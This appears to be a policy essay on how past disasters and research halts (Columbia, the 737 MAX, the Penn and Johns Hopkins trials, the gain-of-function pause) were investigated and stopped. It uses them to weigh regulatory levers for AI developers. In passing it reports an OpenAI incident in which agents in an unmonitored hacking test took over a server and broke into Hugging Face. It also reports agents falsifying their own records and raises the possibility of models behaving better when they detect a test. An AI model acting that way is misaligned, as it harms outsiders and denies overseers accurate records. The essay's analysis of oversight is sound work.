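The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA appointed the investigators itself, and rewrote their charter after members of Congress questioned their independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* describes almost seven months of work by 13 members and more than 120 staff, with help from about 400 NASA engineers. They held over 200 formal interviews. METR's team at OpenAI had far fewer resources, which helps to explain why its critics want AI incidents investigated the way crashes are.

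The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, superheated air came in through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. Some NASA engineers doubted that anything as light as foam could do this. To test this, the board had a similar piece fired at a real wing panel at more than 500 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

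The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) warns that investigators often find the part that broke, blame the person closest to it, and leave everyone believing the problem is solved. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's evidence was mostly about how NASA had treated earlier warnings. Foam from the fuel tank had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. Two missions before Columbia's last, a large piece had come off the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia, and NASA launched the next shuttle without explaining why. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning behind that launch and called it "lousy" in an email.

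Engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. They relied on a computer model for a piece of debris 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for. The board said NASA had reversed the burden of proof, because a dangerous operation should have to be proved safe. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar choice on 27 June.

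Giving the organisation as much weight as the physical cause was a judgement that could not be tested by repeating the mission under better managers. The strongest support for it comes from the explosion of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission that investigated it had also found schedule pressure and a safety staff with too little independence. NASA repaired the faulty rocket joint but kept many of the same habits, and it lost another shuttle when a different part failed. The comparison with OpenAI is limited because NASA's managers had 22 years to get used to foam coming loose, far longer than the six weeks or so that OpenAI's staff had to get used to message boards.

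### What became of the independent technical authority

NASA could grant a waiver to let a shuttle fly with a part that did not meet its safety requirements. By 2003 it was tracking 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone 10 years without review. The Shuttle Program controlled the waivers and also had to keep to a schedule and a budget. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

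The board therefore recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA already had safety offices, and had told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But safety staff depended on the Shuttle Program for most of their money and were largely silent while Columbia was in orbit. Requiring a waiver makes a manager persuade someone else before going ahead, rather than leaving a junior employee to persuade the manager to stop. If OpenAI had required monitors on every test and given someone outside the research team the power to grant exceptions, somebody would have had to ask permission to run ExploitGym without monitors.

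The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's submarine programme, where managers cannot relax a safety requirement on their own. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking probably explains some of the gap, but the two groups also had different rockets and budgets.

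NASA set up the authority in 2005, although the board had not made it a condition of flying again. The chief engineer gave selected engineers personal warrants, and a central fund paid for their work. About a year later, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. This ended the separate network of warrant holders, but programme managers still could not change safety requirements.

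In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. Their objections had at least reached the person in charge, unlike the engineers' worries about Columbia.

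NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes them as carrying out the board's recommendation. Under NASA policy, the relevant authority must approve or agree to any decision that leaves a safety risk. NASA reviewed the system in 2018 and kept its structure, according to its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018).

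These authorities did not prevent the problems with Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft that carried two astronauts to the space station in 2024. Its thrusters failed on the way, and NASA brought the crew home in another vehicle. In February 2026 the agency put the flight in the same category of mishap as Challenger and Columbia. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure "is not hardware. It's decision making and leadership", Michigan Public (2026) reported. NASA was still finding the same kind of fault more than 20 years after Columbia, even though it had the offices the board wanted, or similar ones.

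### The House inquiry into the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's type certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

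In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

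Democratic staff on the House committee wrote the report after an 18-month inquiry. It links the design to pressure from Airbus, which was selling a rival plane that used less fuel. Boeing wanted to tell airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots did need it. Drawing attention to MCAS, a new flight-control system, would have made a training requirement more likely. Boeing played the system down to the FAA and left it out of the pilots' manual.

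The regulator, the FAA, also contributed to the failure. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and some of them did not report safety problems they knew about. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, but the agency let it keep flying. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient".

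A licence did not protect Boeing 737 MAX passengers when the regulator relied so heavily on Boeing's own staff. Any plan to license AI developers has to deal with this problem, because most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

### What happened to Boeing and its employees

Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits, and in 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged only one person over the crashes, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, whom they accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

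Boeing itself faced a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Boeing and the department reached a new settlement in 2025, worth about $1.1 billion, and that November the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request.

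In the 2021 agreement, the Justice Department blamed two Boeing technical pilots and said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it. The House committee blamed the company's culture. They differed partly because a fraud charge requires a particular lie by a particular person, while a committee can describe a pattern to which hundreds of people contributed. A prosecution over the Hugging Face break-in would face the same difficulty, and might end with the trial of a single engineer because of an embarrassing message.

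### Four official stops

After the second crash, the FAA banned the MAX from carrying passengers. The ban restricted a product, and Boeing could keep testing the plane. The three medical halts applied to research itself.

| What officials stopped | Legal lever | Scope | Length | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX flights, 2019 | Aviation licence | All passenger flights in the United States | 20 months | New MCAS software and simulator training for pilots |
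| Gene-therapy trials at the University of Pennsylvania, 2000 | Permission to test an unapproved treatment on people | Eight applications, five with active studies | Indefinite, and more than a year in practice | A monitoring plan, a review of every study and the regulator's agreement |
| Research on people at Johns Hopkins, 2001 | Condition of federal funding | About 2,400 studies | Three days in full, with restrictions for 13 months | A repair plan, then proper committee review of each study |
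| Some research on three types of virus, 2014 | Release of federal funding | New funding, with 18 existing projects first identified | 38 months | A new federal policy with review before funding |

### Gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped that trial at once. It then spent about seven weeks inspecting the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and on 21 January 2000 it stopped the institute's other trials as well.

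The FDA could do this because anyone in the United States who wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first file an application with the agency, regardless of who pays for the trial. The sponsor can start 30 days later unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can impose a "clinical hold" at any time if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk.

Inspectors listed 18 possible violations. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000), the institute had allegedly enrolled at least one ineligible patient and had not reported monkey deaths in earlier tests until after Gelsinger died. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reported that the institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused his death.

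The FDA did not have to settle that dispute before it acted, or show that the other seven applications had led to any harm. It reasoned in its letter that poor oversight of one trial raised "substantial concerns" about the rest (FDA, 2000). Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher standard.

To restart, the institute had to name everyone responsible for overseeing its studies and list their duties. It also had to confirm that each study had followed its approved plan, or report where it had not, and then wait for the FDA to say the answer was satisfactory. A regulator that demands a list of names in advance makes Thompson's problem of many hands much smaller.

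A year later, the university planned to abandon six of the trials and asked to resume two, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001). Its provost said the scientific reason for many of the trials had passed. That is a real drawback of a long halt, though it may also mean some of the trials had little value. According to Distillations, the university eventually closed the programme and paid the government $514,000, and the institute's director, James Wilson, accepted five years of limits on his research in 2005.

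Officials also discovered that 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill over seven years, and that researchers had reported only 39 of those cases as promptly as the rules required. AI developers may do better, but the figure suggests that a reporting law achieves little if nobody checks the laboratories.

### Johns Hopkins and Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled hexamethonium, which the FDA had never approved for inhaling, and died of lung damage in June 2001. The first volunteer to inhale it had coughed and been short of breath for eight days. The researchers gave the chemical to others before that volunteer had recovered and before reporting the symptoms to the committee responsible for protecting volunteers.

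The federal Office for Human Research Protections visited Johns Hopkins from 16 to 18 July. The next day, it halted research by suspending the assurance that covered the medical school and six related institutions (Office for Human Research Protections, 2001). An assurance is a document in which an institution promises to follow federal rules on research with people. Without one, it cannot carry out such research with federal support. The institutions could continue to treat people already enrolled in a study if stopping would be bad for those people.

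The order affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Hopkins called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", and Maryland's two senators asked the government to hear the university out first. The suspension did not cover privately sponsored trials, according to BioCentury's *HHS sanctions Johns Hopkins* (2001).

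Hopkins sent the office a repair plan on 21 July, and the office lifted the full suspension the following day. Political pressure may well have played a part in the quick reversal, but restrictions remained. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) let a study that needed full review resume only if a committee had properly discussed and approved it at a meeting within the past year. Most of these studies had not had that review. About 750 studies could resume, and the others had to wait their turn. Hopkins also had to send monthly progress reports.

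The restrictions ended in August 2002, after officials visited again and found what the Office for Human Research Protections (2002) called "a markedly enhanced system". The medical school had doubled its review committees from two to four and hired more staff to support them. OpenAI also restarted its largest training run quickly, in August 2026, but no outsider set the conditions for the restart or checked whether they were met.

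The office warned Hopkins about its reviews in October 2000, and Hopkins replied in December. But officials did not realise that the committees never discussed most of the studies they approved until they visited and spent three days reading records, interviewing staff and listening to recordings of meetings. A regulator that relies on an AI developer's written answers could easily miss something similar.

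### The pause in virus research

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that altered influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in ways expected to make them more harmful or more contagious in mammals, a type of "gain-of-function" research (U.S. Government, 2014). Nobody had died because of this research. The government was responding to unrelated accidents that year in which federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other dangerous material.

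The pause was only partly mandatory. Work under existing federal contracts stopped, but the government asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Agencies could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security (U.S. Government, 2014). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, first identified 18 projects that might be affected, then discussed the details with the scientists.

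Officials expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three times as long. The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Senator Sanders' proposed pause in AI development could also last longer than planned. Still, the government did pause research because of risk alone, which is what supporters of an AI pause want.

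In July 2026 the government went further and banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years and must also monitor some research the government does not fund, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But a laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore the ban. Stopping such research nationwide would require a new statute, according to a footnote in the U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026).

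### Which levers would work on an AI developer

Withholding funding is the weakest way to put pressure on a company like OpenAI, whose money comes from investors and customers. Hopkins, by contrast, received more from the NIH than any other medical school, so it could not hold out for long. The government buys AI services and could require safe testing in its contracts, but a developer with more than a billion users could afford to lose that business.

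The FDA's power would be far more useful because it applies to privately funded research. No American or European regulator has to approve an AI training run or a hacking test before it starts. If a regulator had held that role and could have acted on the FDA's standard, it could have put all similar tests on hold after agents took over the server in July, and OpenAI could not have restarted them without its approval.

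Such a regulator would have had to learn about the server before it could act, and then act much faster than medical regulators did. The FDA took four months to extend its hold to the other trials in Pennsylvania, and Hopkins kept its assurance for almost seven weeks after Roche died. An official hold is therefore better suited to preventing a restart than to interrupting an attack. A hold would also have to cover whole testing programmes, because no agency could read a separate application for each of the thousands of runs a developer starts.

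A manufacturer needs a permit from the FAA to fly even an experimental aircraft, and the permit limits where and how the aircraft may fly. Boeing tested its repaired MAX under such a permit while passenger flights were still banned. A similar permit for AI could allow hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet. It would be harder to enforce, because a company can copy a trained model's files to another data centre, while an aircraft needs a runway and people can see it.

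Without any new law, a developer could give the power over waivers to an engineer whose budget and career do not depend on the research team. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may already have the authority to insist on this. But the arrangement works only to the extent that the chief executive is willing to accept a refusal, as Griffin's decision in 2006 showed.

Medical rules also protect research volunteers rather than outsiders. Gelsinger and Roche had agreed to take part in an experiment, even if nobody had told them enough about its risks, but Hugging Face had not. ExploitGym had no volunteers, so a committee that protects them would have had little to review. Virus research is a closer match because the danger is an escape that harms outsiders, but there the government has relied on its control of funding, which is the least effective way to influence a private company.

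AI research should, in one respect, be easier to stop than medical research. Halting a medical trial can deprive sick people of treatment, which is why Hopkins could continue treating some of its patients. Stopping ExploitGym would have delayed useful information about what the models could do, but nobody's health depended on the research.

It may be harder to tell when AI research can safely restart than when shuttle flights or drug trials can, because an AI system can affect the evidence about its own safety. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records. A regulator deciding whether to lift a hold would need logs that the agents could not access, and would have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.
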